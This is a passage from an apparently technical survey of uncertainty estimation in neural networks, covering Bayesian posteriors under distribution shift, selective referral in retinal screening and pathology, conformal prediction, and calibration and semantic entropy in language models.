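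Inputs that are always zero are easy to find and remove, but the same thing happens whenever some combination of inputs never varies in training. Suppose a car has two sensors that always give the same reading in training, and the data show only that $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. The difference between the two weights then keeps its prior distribution. If one sensor later reads 3 and the other fails and reads 0, the Bayesian network's output has a mean of 1.5, half the correct value of 3, but its variance of 4.5 shows that the prediction is uncertain. Ordinary training with weight decay would set both weights to 0.5 and give 1.5 with no sign of uncertainty.

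The follow-up paper tested this explanation on real networks. In directions where the training images hardly varied, the first-layer weights from HMC followed the prior almost exactly, while those from ordinary training were close to zero. Adding noise to test images along the 50 directions of least variation hurt the Bayesian average but barely affected the ordinary network. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of most variation. This also explains why random noise was among the worst corruptions for HMC. It breaks up regular patterns between neighbouring pixels, whereas rotating or shifting an image mostly preserves them.

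Cooling the posterior reduces the damage in the toy case. At $T = 0.01$, the variance of $w_2$ falls from 1 to 0.01, and its contribution to the output falls from 9 to 0.09. On real images, however, this temperature improved results for some kinds of noise, worsened them for changes in brightness, and made little difference on average.

Izmailov and colleagues had more success with a new prior, EmpCov, which gives first-layer weights a small variance in directions along which the training inputs hardly vary. With this prior, the Bayesian networks were competitive with deep ensembles on changed data, though they still did worse than a single ordinary network on images with altered contrast. A network that ignores every unfamiliar signal is robust to a faulty pixel, but its uncertainty may not rise when a scene is new.

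### Is the Bayesian approach worth its cost?

In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues asked what use a more accurate approximation would be if the true posterior was poor. They pointed out that no company had announced using Bayesian neural networks in its products, and that other kinds of ensemble might be more practical. Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC gave the best results on most of their problems, and took this as a reason to look for better approximations. They did not recommend HMC itself for practical use.

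Their figures support a position between these two. One run of SGLD took 10,000 passes through the data, as many as training 20 ordinary networks. It nearly matched HMC on clean images and had the highest accuracy in the table on corrupted ones. But it produced 900 networks, and a system would have to store them and run all or some of them for every prediction. The ensemble took 25,000 passes for 50 networks, and most of an ensemble's benefit comes from the first five.

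In 2024, Papamarkou and co-authors, including Aitchison and Andrew Gordon Wilson, defended the field in a position paper, *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*. Wilson had also co-authored both of the 2021 HMC papers. They argued that researchers concentrate too much on accuracy with large image and text datasets. In their view, Bayesian methods have more to offer where data are scarce, where a model has to keep learning or choose what to learn from, and where a wrong answer has serious consequences. They acknowledged that the amount of computation required and the choice of prior remain problems. Their case rests mostly on what these methods could do for large models, so it is less persuasive to a reader who wants proof of large gains in practice.

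The most direct answer to the complaint about computation is an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), which Shen and co-authors presented in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024). It is a form of variational inference, with a separate normal distribution for each weight. During training, IVON estimates how sharply the loss curves as each weight changes, and gives narrower distributions to weights that the data determine more precisely. Adam, the optimiser most people use for large networks, already tracks a similar quantity for each weight, so IVON needs about the same amount of computation. Shen and co-authors reported that IVON matched or beat Adam when they trained image classifiers and the language model GPT-2 from scratch, and that it gave better uncertainty estimates.

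If that holds up, developers of large models could get a usable distribution over the weights with almost no extra computation during training, though averaging several draws would still multiply the computation needed for each prediction. We still wouldn't know whether such a distribution is close to the true posterior, because nobody can run 61 million passes through a large language model's training data to check. The results on corrupted images also suggest that closeness to the posterior is the wrong goal if the prior is poor. IVON could in principle have the same weakness as HMC. A weight attached to an input that is always zero has no effect on the loss, so the loss doesn't curve in that direction, and the weight's distribution should drift back to the prior. A developer can check for this by comparing IVON with a small ensemble on changed data, using NLL or the Brier score.

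## Retinal screening: sending uncertain cases to a doctor

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is a leading cause of blindness. Screening programmes look for it by photographing the back of the eye. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) explain in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* that early detection can prevent loss of vision, but reading the photographs takes more time than doctors have. A network could read most of them and refer the ones it is unsure about to a doctor. Unlike the operator in Tempe, the doctor would have time to look properly, so this should be a favourable case for uncertainty estimates.

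### When to refer

C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should decline to answer in papers of 1957 and 1970 on automatic recognition, such as reading printed characters. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a referral costs 0.1. If the network's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, keeping the case costs $1-p$ on average. The network should therefore refer the case when $1-p$ is more than 0.1, which means when its confidence is below 0.9. For other costs, it should refer when

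$$p < 1 - \frac{\text{cost of a referral}}{\text{cost of an error}}.$$

The rule gives the lowest average penalty only if the confidence is calibrated. Suppose a network assigns 0.95 confidence to a group of photographs but is right on only 80% of them. The rule keeps them all, with an average penalty of 0.20 each, when referring them would have given 0.10. Underconfidence also raises the average penalty. If a network assigns 0.85 confidence to cases it gets right 97% of the time, the rule refers them at a penalty of 0.10 each, when keeping them would have given an average of 0.03.

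In screening, missing the disease is worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose the loss is 1 for a missed disease, 0.2 for a false alarm and 0.05 for a referral, and let $p$ now be the probability of disease. The expected loss is then $p$ for answering "healthy" and $0.2(1-p)$ for answering "diseased", so referral has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is between 0.05 and 0.75. The range is not centred on 0.5 because the two errors have different losses.

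Real costs are hard to put into numbers. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) reports that Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener rejected cost models for this reason and instead studied the trade-off between errors and referrals. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on that trade-off. A clinic can set a maximum error rate and let the model handle as many cases as possible within it, or set the share of cases the model handles and minimise the errors among them. The second option suits a clinic whose doctors can look at only, say, 20% of the photographs.

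### Ranking and the risk–coverage curve

A clinic that refers a fixed share of cases needs the network to rank the likely errors as the most uncertain. The confidences don't have to be calibrated for this. For example, halving every confidence would ruin the calibration but wouldn't change the ranking.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used the risk–coverage curve to measure this. Coverage is the share of cases the network keeps, and risk is its error rate on them. The 100 predictions from the worked example on calibration give three points on such a curve:

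| Cases kept | Coverage | Errors | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 23 | 23% |
| Confidence 0.80 or 0.95 | 80% | 14 | 17.5% |
| Confidence 0.95 only | 50% | 8 | 16% |

Correcting the confidences to 0.84, 0.80 and 0.55 would not change this table, but it would change which cases Chow's rule refers. With a referral cost of 0.1, the original network keeps 50 cases and refers 50, at a total cost of 13 (8 for errors and 5 for referrals). The corrected network refers all 100, at a cost of 10. A clinic cannot find the threshold that minimises cost from good ranking alone.

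Geifman and El-Yaniv also showed how to set a threshold without calibrated confidences. Their method takes a trained network, some labelled examples it did not train on, a maximum error rate and a small probability $\delta$ of exceeding that rate. It tries different thresholds and calculates, for each, the highest true error rate that is reasonably compatible with the errors it observes. If 500 kept examples contain no errors, for instance, this bound $b$ solves $(1-b)^{500} = \delta$. With $\delta = 0.001$, it is 1.4%. (Because the method tries several thresholds, it uses a slightly stricter $\delta$ for each.)

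On CIFAR-10, their network was wrong on about 6.5% of the photographs. With a target error rate of 1%, it kept 79% of the test photographs and was wrong on 0.9% of those it kept. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled examples. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) later trained the classifier and its referral rule together, and reported fewer errors when keeping the same share of cases.

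### The first retinal tests

Leibig and colleagues used photographs from a Kaggle competition, 35,126 for training and 53,576 for testing. Clinicians had graded each one from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (the most advanced stage). The researchers ran their network many times with Monte Carlo dropout and used the spread of its outputs as their measure of uncertainty.

When detecting any retinopathy, the network was right on about 87% of the photographs. After it referred the most uncertain 20% to a doctor, it was right on at least 90% of the rest. Without referrals, it would have made about 13 errors per 100 photographs. The referrals caught about five of these, while random referrals would have caught between two and three.

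Leibig and colleagues also measured the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random diseased photograph gets a higher disease score than a random healthy one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Messidor is a separate set of 1,200 photographs that they did not use for training.

| Test photographs | Disease to detect | AUC, none referred | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
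|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Mild or worse | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle | Moderate or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor | Mild or worse | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor | Moderate or worse | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

The referrals also made some medical sense. Clinicians had graded some patients as healthy in one eye and diseased in the other, so a doctor would want to see them again. At one threshold, photographs of these patients made up nearly 20% of those referred and only about 8% of the rest, although the network processed each eye separately.

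Referral worked less well when it was based on the ordinary output of a single run. For mild disease, it gave a lower AUC than random referral until about 30% of the photographs had gone to a doctor. Leibig and colleagues concluded that Bayesian methods were necessary.

Dropout was much less useful for recognising photographs that were not of retinas. The network's uncertainty for everyday pictures from ImageNet overlapped heavily with its uncertainty for the Kaggle retinas. Its uncertainty was often high for real retinas too, so a high value didn't mean that a picture showed something else. A second network, which learned to reconstruct the first one's internal features, clearly separated the everyday pictures from the retinas.

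Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, turned this experiment into a public benchmark. They trained small networks of 2.5 million weights to detect moderate or worse disease, the level that threatens sight. They then tested them on APTOS, a set of photographs from India taken with different equipment. The table gives the accuracy on the photographs that each method kept:

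| Method | Kaggle: none referred | 30% | 50% | India: none referred | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 84.2% | 84.9% | 86.1% | 76.5% | 77.7% | 77.5% |
| Dropout | 84.5% | 87.1% | 91.3% | 78.6% | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6% | 86.1% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3% | 88.1% | 92.4% | 79.4% | 82.8% | 87.1% |

The methods started out about equally accurate on the Kaggle photographs, so the later differences reflect how well each method's uncertainty scores separated its errors from its correct answers. Referral still helped on the Indian photographs for every method except the plain network. But accuracies in the mid-80s are only a few points better than the 81% a program would get by labeling every Kaggle test photograph "healthy", since only 19% of them showed sight-threatening disease.

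### Another country and more severe disease

In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022), Band, Rudner and colleagues extended the benchmark with networks about ten times larger. For each method, they tried at least 32 settings and trained six networks with the best setting. In one test, they trained on the Kaggle photographs, which came from the United States, and tested on 2,929 photographs from India. In another, they removed the two most severe grades from the training data and tested on 3,524 photographs with those grades.

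The last column of the table, calculated from their accuracies, shows the share of all errors that would have gone to the doctor with the most uncertain half of the photographs. Referring a random half would catch 50%.

| Test photographs | Method | Accuracy, none referred | 50% referred | 70% referred | Errors caught at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Plain network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 96.5% | 82% |
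| | Dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 98.1% | 86% |
| | Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 97.2% | 97.9% | 86% |
| | Variational inference | 85.7% | 94.5% | 95.9% | 81% |
| India | Plain network | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% | 55% |
| | Dropout | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% | 55% |
| | Deep ensemble | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% | 70% |
| | Variational inference | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% | 75% |
| Severe disease | Plain network | 74.4% | 93.2% | 98.6% | 87% |
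| | Dropout | 86.4% | 99.5% | 100% | 98% |
| | Deep ensemble | 74.5% | 89.8% | 97.0% | 80% |
| | Variational inference | 71.5% | 86.7% | 94.1% | 77% |

Referral worked well for severe disease. The plain network missed a quarter of these patients, but its uncertainty was usually high for the ones it missed. On the Indian photographs, using the plain network or dropout to choose which patients to refer worked little better than choosing at random. The plain network was right on 85.4% of the photographs with the lowest uncertainty, slightly below its accuracy on the full set.

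A hospital could easily have overlooked this, because every method had a higher AUC on the Indian photographs than on the American ones when it referred no patients to a doctor. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) requires screening software to detect at least 85% of people with sight-threatening disease and to clear at least 80% of those without it. Nearly all the methods met this standard on the Indian photographs, but only the dropout networks met it on the American ones.

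Band and colleagues were even more critical of most methods on the Indian photographs, concluding that using uncertainty to refer patients hurt performance because the AUC fell as the networks referred more patients. The plain network's AUC dropped from 92.2% to 80.1% at 50% referral and to 55.4% at 70%. Accuracy, however, mostly improved slightly with referral.

Accuracy and AUC can disagree when most of the easy cases are healthy. Suppose a network keeps 100 photographs, of which 90 are healthy and 10 diseased. It scores five of the diseased photographs above all the healthy ones and the other five below them. Its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance, yet its accuracy can be 95%. The AUC is low because the network confidently missed disease in five patients. A clinic should therefore count missed disease among the photographs the network keeps, since neither accuracy nor AUC measures this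 directly. False alarms matter less here, because patients the network labels "diseased" are sent to an eye specialist anyway.

Filos and colleagues got the opposite result on the same Indian photographs. Their AUC was lower than on the American photographs when nobody was referred, and it rose as more patients were referred. The larger networks, the different image processing or the tuning could explain the difference. A hospital can't assume that one network's referral curve will apply to another, even for the same patients.

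Band and colleagues' results also show that better calibration does not always come with better ranking of errors. On severe disease, the plain network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.23, about twice its ECE on familiar photographs, but it still tended to give its mistakes higher uncertainty than its correct answers. On the Indian photographs, dropout had a lower ECE than variational inference (0.09 against 0.13) but caught many fewer of its errors.

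Both the plain network and dropout gave a random Indian photograph a higher uncertainty than a random American one only 38% of the time, so they were usually more certain about the Indian photographs, which were the unfamiliar ones. Dropout was also more certain about severe disease than about the milder grades it had trained on. That did no harm, because severe disease is mostly easier to see and dropout was usually right about it.

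Band and colleagues considerably improved both accuracy and referral on the Indian test photographs by using 733 separate Indian photographs, together with American ones, to choose each method's settings. The networks did not train on any photographs from India. A hospital with a few hundred labelled photographs of its own patients can choose settings in the same way.

Researchers still use these methods for retinal screening. Akter, Ahad and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-enhanced deep learning for diabetic retinopathy diagnosis*, measure uncertainty as the variance across repeated random runs and add a separate score for image quality.

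### Why plain confidence is hard to beat

In the retinal studies, plain networks mostly did worse than dropout. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) ran a wider test in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* and judged plain networks' confidence more favourably. They compared methods from four research fields that all try to detect a classifier's mistakes but rarely compare their results. The data included wildlife photographs, corrupted images and tissue slides from different hospitals. They scored each method by averaging its error rate over all levels of coverage.

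Jaeger and colleagues found that no method from the literature beat softmax confidence across the realistic kinds of failure. Softmax confidence, which they took to include softmax values averaged over dropout runs, was best or close to best on familiar data and on every kind of change except new classes. Specialised detectors won mainly on images unrelated to the task. Measures that should respond to epistemic uncertainty did no better on changed data, so they could not separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

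Dropout was unreliable on the tissue slides. With a vision transformer, the average error rate on slides from an unfamiliar hospital was 6% for plain confidence and 30% for confidence averaged over dropout runs. With a convolutional network, the rates were 14% and 15%.

Part of the disagreement with earlier studies may come from rounding. A gap of 20 between two logits gives a softmax confidence of about 0.999999998, and a gap of 30 gives one even closer to 1. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores both as exactly 1, so their order is lost. On CIFAR-10, such rounding affected 82% of the vision transformer's confidences and more than tripled its average error rate over all levels of coverage. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit arithmetic or dividing the logits by a temperature first.

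This could have affected the retinal results too, though that is a guess. Band and colleagues' plain network had an average negative log-likelihood of 2.68 on the Indian photographs. If nearly all of this came from the 14% it got wrong, the network typically gave the correct answer for those photographs a probability of a few billionths, which is small enough for rounding to create ties.

### Intensive-care records

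In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested uncertainty estimates on hospital records, which are tables of measurements rather than images. Their networks used the first 48 hours of data from an intensive-care stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. They trained networks on about 21,000 stays at a Boston hospital, and separately on about 38,000 from hospitals across the United States.

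The researchers left a group of patients, such as people with epilepsy or planned admissions, out of the training data and checked whether the networks were less certain about that group. Almost none were, except when the group was newborns, whose measurements differ the most from everyone else's.

Some of these results may not be failures. If a network predicts deaths among epilepsy patients as accurately as among other patients, its predictions for them need not be less certain. Jaeger and colleagues make this point about the whole field, where researchers often test whether a method detects unusual data when they want it to detect wrong answers.

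In the second test, Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as a faulty device or a typing error might. Most networks became more certain as the value became less plausible, a failure that is harder to excuse than the first. This happens because the logit can grow with the input. If a normal value adds 0.5 to the logit for death, a value 1,000 times as large adds about 500, and the predicted probability becomes practically 1. Every member of an ensemble can make the same mistake, so averaging doesn't help. Simple models of the data itself, which never predict deaths, did detect the corrupted values. A hospital can also catch such errors without a network by checking each value against a list of permitted ranges.

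### When the doctor can be wrong too

Chow's rule treats a referral as having a fixed cost, but doctors make mistakes, and not on the same cases as a network. Suppose a network is 70% likely to be right about a blurred photograph, and the doctor is 60% likely to be right. Referring the photograph makes the outcome worse, although the network is unsure. On a photograph with subtle early signs, the network might be 85% likely to be right and the doctor 95%. Ignoring the cost of the doctor's time, the best rule is to refer a case when

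$$P(\text{doctor is right} \mid x) > P(\text{network is right} \mid x).$$

David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced "learning to defer" in 2018, in which a network takes the decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses into account during training. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave a simple way to do this in 2020. Their network has one more output than there are classes, which stands for "defer". For a training example with correct answer $y$, the loss is

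$$-\log g_y - \mathbb{1}[\text{doctor was right}]\,\log g_{\text{defer}},$$

where the outputs $g$ come from one softmax and add up to 1. The second term rewards deferral on the kinds of cases that the doctor gets right. If the doctor is right with probability $e$ and class $k$ has probability $p_k$, the loss is lowest at

$$g_k = \frac{p_k}{1+e}, \qquad g_{\text{defer}} = \frac{e}{1+e}.$$

The largest output is therefore "defer" exactly when $e$ is larger than every $p_k$. For the blurred photograph, with class probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and $e = 0.6$, the outputs are 0.44 and 0.19 for the two classes and 0.38 for "defer", so the network classifies the photograph itself. If the doctor were right 95% of the time ($e = 0.95$), the outputs would be 0.36, 0.15 and 0.49, and the network would defer.

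Training this way requires the correct answers and a record of what doctors decided on the same cases. It also fits the system to those doctors, so if a hospital replaces specialists with junior staff, $e$ changes but the network keeps deferring as before.

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Google researchers published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, applies the idea to existing AI systems. It learns the range of scores in which clinicians were more reliable than the AI system, using only the system's score for each patient, the clinician's decision and the eventual diagnosis. It then refers patients whose scores fall in that range to a clinician. In a simulation on past British breast screening cases, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual procedure of two readers with arbitration, without missing more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload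 by 66%. The clinicians had made their decisions without knowing that a machine would have referred the patient to them, and knowing this might change their decisions.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any network's output into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a 10% error target:

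1. Take 99 photographs that the network did not train on and whose correct answers are known.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct answer, so a high score means a bad prediction.
3. Sort the scores and find the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.60.
4. For a new photograph, list every answer whose own score would be at most 0.60, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.40.

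If the network gives "diseased" 0.75 and "healthy" 0.25, the list contains only "diseased". If it gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the list contains both, and the photograph goes to a doctor. With a lower threshold, the list can also be empty, which is another reason to send the photograph to a doctor.

In general, with $n$ photographs and an error target of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list contains the right answer. This holds even if the network is poorly calibrated or inaccurate, although a bad network produces more lists with two answers.

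In conformal prediction, "coverage" means how often the list contains the right answer, rather than the share of cases a network keeps. The 90% is an average over all patients, and it promises less than a clinic might think:

- It doesn't apply to each group of patients. If 80 of 100 patients are healthy and 20 diseased, the lists could be right for all the healthy patients and only half of the diseased ones. A developer can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each class.
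- It is not the accuracy on the cases the network keeps. If 50 of 100 lists contain both answers, those are always right. All ten errors could then fall among the other 50, an error rate of 20%.
- It is also an average over possible sets of 99 photographs. For any one set, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. With 999 photographs, the difference is about one point.

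Geifman and El-Yaniv's method is closer to what a screening programme needs because it limits the error rate among the cases the model doesn't refer to a doctor. Neither guarantee holds when the new patients differ from those used to set the threshold, as when a threshold set on American photographs is applied to Indian ones.

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* describes a test of the method on prostate biopsies. The system was trained on 7,788 biopsies from 1,192 men. On 794 test cases, it made 14 errors in detecting cancer without conformal prediction. Adding conformal prediction reduced the errors to one, but flagged 175 cases (22%) as unreliable and needing a second look.

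On atypical prostate tissue, errors fell from 44 to three, or from 25% to 2% of the cases. But the system flagged 80% of these cases, so the error rate among the roughly 36 it did not flag was about 8%. Still, flagging most of the atypical tissue seems to be the right response. The method also detected a change of scanner from 49 samples, and a change of both laboratory and scanner from ten, so a hospital could check a new site before relying on the system there.

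### TRUECAM

TRUECAM, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026, combines several of these methods. It is software that wraps around an existing AI model, and so far it has mainly been used to distinguish two types of lung cancer on tissue slides. To illustrate the problem, Vanderbilt Health, where some of TRUECAM's developers work, describes a network trained on African mammals that may confidently label a South American jaguar as a leopard.

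A digital slide is so large that software divides it into small tiles. TRUECAM uses SNGP, the distance-aware network from Liu and colleagues, to recognise slides that fall outside its task. It then discards tiles that are too ambiguous to judge and applies conformal prediction to the result. The conformal guarantee fails on unfamiliar slides, so it helps to remove as many as possible first, provided that the calibration slides go through the same filter.

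According to LabMedica's *Uncertainty-Aware AI Tool Improves Digital Pathology for Cancer Subtyping*, the tests included data from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong and tissue from breast, brain and kidney cancers. The system met its error targets and left difficult cases to pathologists. PolyU (2026), the Hong Kong university that took part in the work, reports that wrapped models were consistently more accurate, robust and fair than unwrapped ones.

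These were computational experiments on existing slides. A model that can decline hard cases will usually be more accurate on the rest, so an accuracy gain is hard to interpret without knowing the share of cases declined. SNGP also needs testing at each new hospital, because slides stained slightly differently may look familiar enough to pass the filter even though the guarantee no longer holds.

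### In the clinic

AI systems already screen for retinal disease. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a doctor interpreting the image. In its trial, with 900 patients at ten primary-care sites, it detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and cleared 91% of the others. It gave a result for 96% of patients and none for the rest, because their photographs were too poor rather than because the diagnosis was uncertain.

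MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial with more than 100,000 women, is the largest trial of using AI to decide how much attention a patient gets. An AI system gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low scores and two read those with high scores, while two read every mammogram in the comparison group. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, showed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appearing between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group, so the reduced reading did no detectable harm. But the score measured the risk of cancer rather than uncertainty about the answer, and a radiologist still saw every image. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for using AI to sort patients than for letting it handle confident cases alone.

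Doctors judge a case differently once they have seen a machine's answer. In an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and co-authors published in 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. If a network refers a case because its prediction is uncertain but still displays that prediction, the doctor may adopt it.

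Elizabeth Bondi and co-authors tested this directly in 2022, with people identifying animals in photographs from wildlife cameras. Participants did best when they knew that the AI system had deferred to them but did not see its prediction. It is uncertain whether doctors would react the same way, but screening software could easily tell them about the deferral and hide the prediction, and the effect would be easy to test.

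Regulators mostly ask how accurate a device is overall. For retinal software of the IDx-DR type, FDA rules require manufacturers to measure sensitivity, specificity and predictive values under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals, and to show how the results vary with the camera and its operator. That last requirement would reveal some of the problems in the Indian photographs. But a manufacturer could report all these figures without showing that a network's uncertain cases are the ones it gets wrong. The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions. Makers will also have to design the systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

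## Language models: stating confidence and declining to answer

A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Gemini, writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a softmax over its whole vocabulary, picks a token and adds it to the text. It therefore outputs a predictive distribution without any extra software. But that distribution gives the probability of each possible next token, and someone who asks about a drug wants to know the probability that the whole answer is true.

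Unlike a retinal screening network, which has two possible answers, a language model can word a single answer in thousands of ways, and it divides its probability among them. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.40, "It's Paris" 0.30, "The capital is Paris" 0.25 and "Lyon" 0.05. The most likely output has a probability of only 0.40, although the three wordings that name Paris add up to 0.95. Bayesian methods would not solve this problem, because every network drawn from a posterior would also spread its probability across different wordings.

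A sentence's probability also falls with its length, because it is the product of the token probabilities. A sentence of 20 tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of 0.12, even if it is certainly true. Researchers often average the log-probabilities and exponentiate the result instead, which gives 0.9 here. That number measures how predictable the wording is, and it can be as high for a false sentence as for a true one.

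### Word probabilities and stated confidence

Token probabilities work well when the wording of an answer can't vary. On a multiple-choice test, the probability of the letter B is the probability of answer B. A method called P(True) turns an open question into a multiple-choice one. A developer shows the model its own proposed answer, asks whether it is (a) true or (b) false, and uses the probability of "a" as the model's confidence in that answer.

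Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The reasoning usually ends up containing the answer, so the model only has to copy it, and the answer's tokens get a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested such a model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. It was right 63% of the time, and the average token probability of its answers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36. Yet these probabilities were better than any other method in that test at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.72. A developer could have used them to choose which answers to check, but not to estimate how likely an answer was to be right.

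A developer can also ask the model to state a confidence, such as 80%, along with its answer. This works even when the model's owner keeps the token probabilities private. But the number is generated text, and ordinary training does little to make it match how often the model is right. Damani and colleagues cite several studies in which models overstated their confidence. However, in one study they cite, by Tian and co-authors, models trained on human feedback stated confidences that were better calibrated than their token probabilities.

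### Semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) compare the meanings of the answers instead of their words. They wanted to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random numbers used to pick tokens. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might answer "KRAS G12C" one time, which is right, and "KRAS G12D" the next.

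The method has three steps:

1. Sample about ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model judges this, with the question as context, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" end up together.
3. Add up the probability in each group $c$ and compute the entropy over groups:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

If the token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can stand in for $P(c)$. Suppose that seven of ten answers name G12C, two name G12D and one names some other protein. The semantic entropy is

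$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.$$

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten meant different things. A program that compared wording instead of meaning could also get 2.30 here, because the seven answers that agree might all be worded differently.

The 0.80 is not a probability of error, so a developer has to choose a threshold for it using questions with known answers. The share of the largest group, 70%, only estimates how often the model gives that answer, although it looks more like a confidence. With ten samples, this estimate typically varies by about 14 percentage points by chance.

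Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with six open models on five sets of questions. Its average AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over wordings, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal activations. The classifier did worse on questions from a different dataset than its training questions. The version of semantic entropy that only counts samples did about as well as the full one. These models were much weaker than today's, and P(True) improved with model size, so semantic entropy's lead may have shrunk since.

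The grouping step can go wrong. Asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The second model put these in different groups, so the method flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

More seriously, the method detects only errors that vary between samples. If a model learned a common misconception from its training text, it may repeat that misconception in all ten samples, which gives a semantic entropy of zero. An ensemble whose members share a mistake fails in the same way. Drawing ten samples also takes about ten times the computation of generating one answer, not counting the comparison of the answers.

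### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) included plots of the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, which included training on people's ratings of answers. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before this training and much less closely afterwards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the plots and explains why one would expect good calibration before reinforcement learning.

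A language model is first pretrained to predict a huge collection of text by minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL), a proper scoring rule. If the model gave too much probability to all the texts it rated above some threshold, scaling those probabilities down would lower the loss. Optimisation should find such a simple improvement, so a well-trained model should have little error of this kind. This argument covers calibration at only one threshold, which is weaker than a low ECE. Reinforcement learning later replaces the NLL with a reward for good answers, and nothing in such a reward keeps the probabilities calibrated.

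Good calibration does not stop a pretrained model from producing falsehoods. A calibrated model with no information about someone's birthday spreads its probability over 365 dates, so whichever date it outputs is almost certainly wrong. It could output "I don't know", but pretraining teaches it to do so only about as often as that answer appears in the training text.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts that follow no pattern, the rate of such errors is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once estimates how many more facts the text never mentions. Later training can teach the model to decline these questions, provided the training rewards declining.

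### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. They examined ten popular benchmarks, including difficult science questions, mathematics and software repair. Nine of them mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess can score higher than declining but never lower, so the best policy is always to answer.

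Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. The instructions would name a threshold $t$ and say that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

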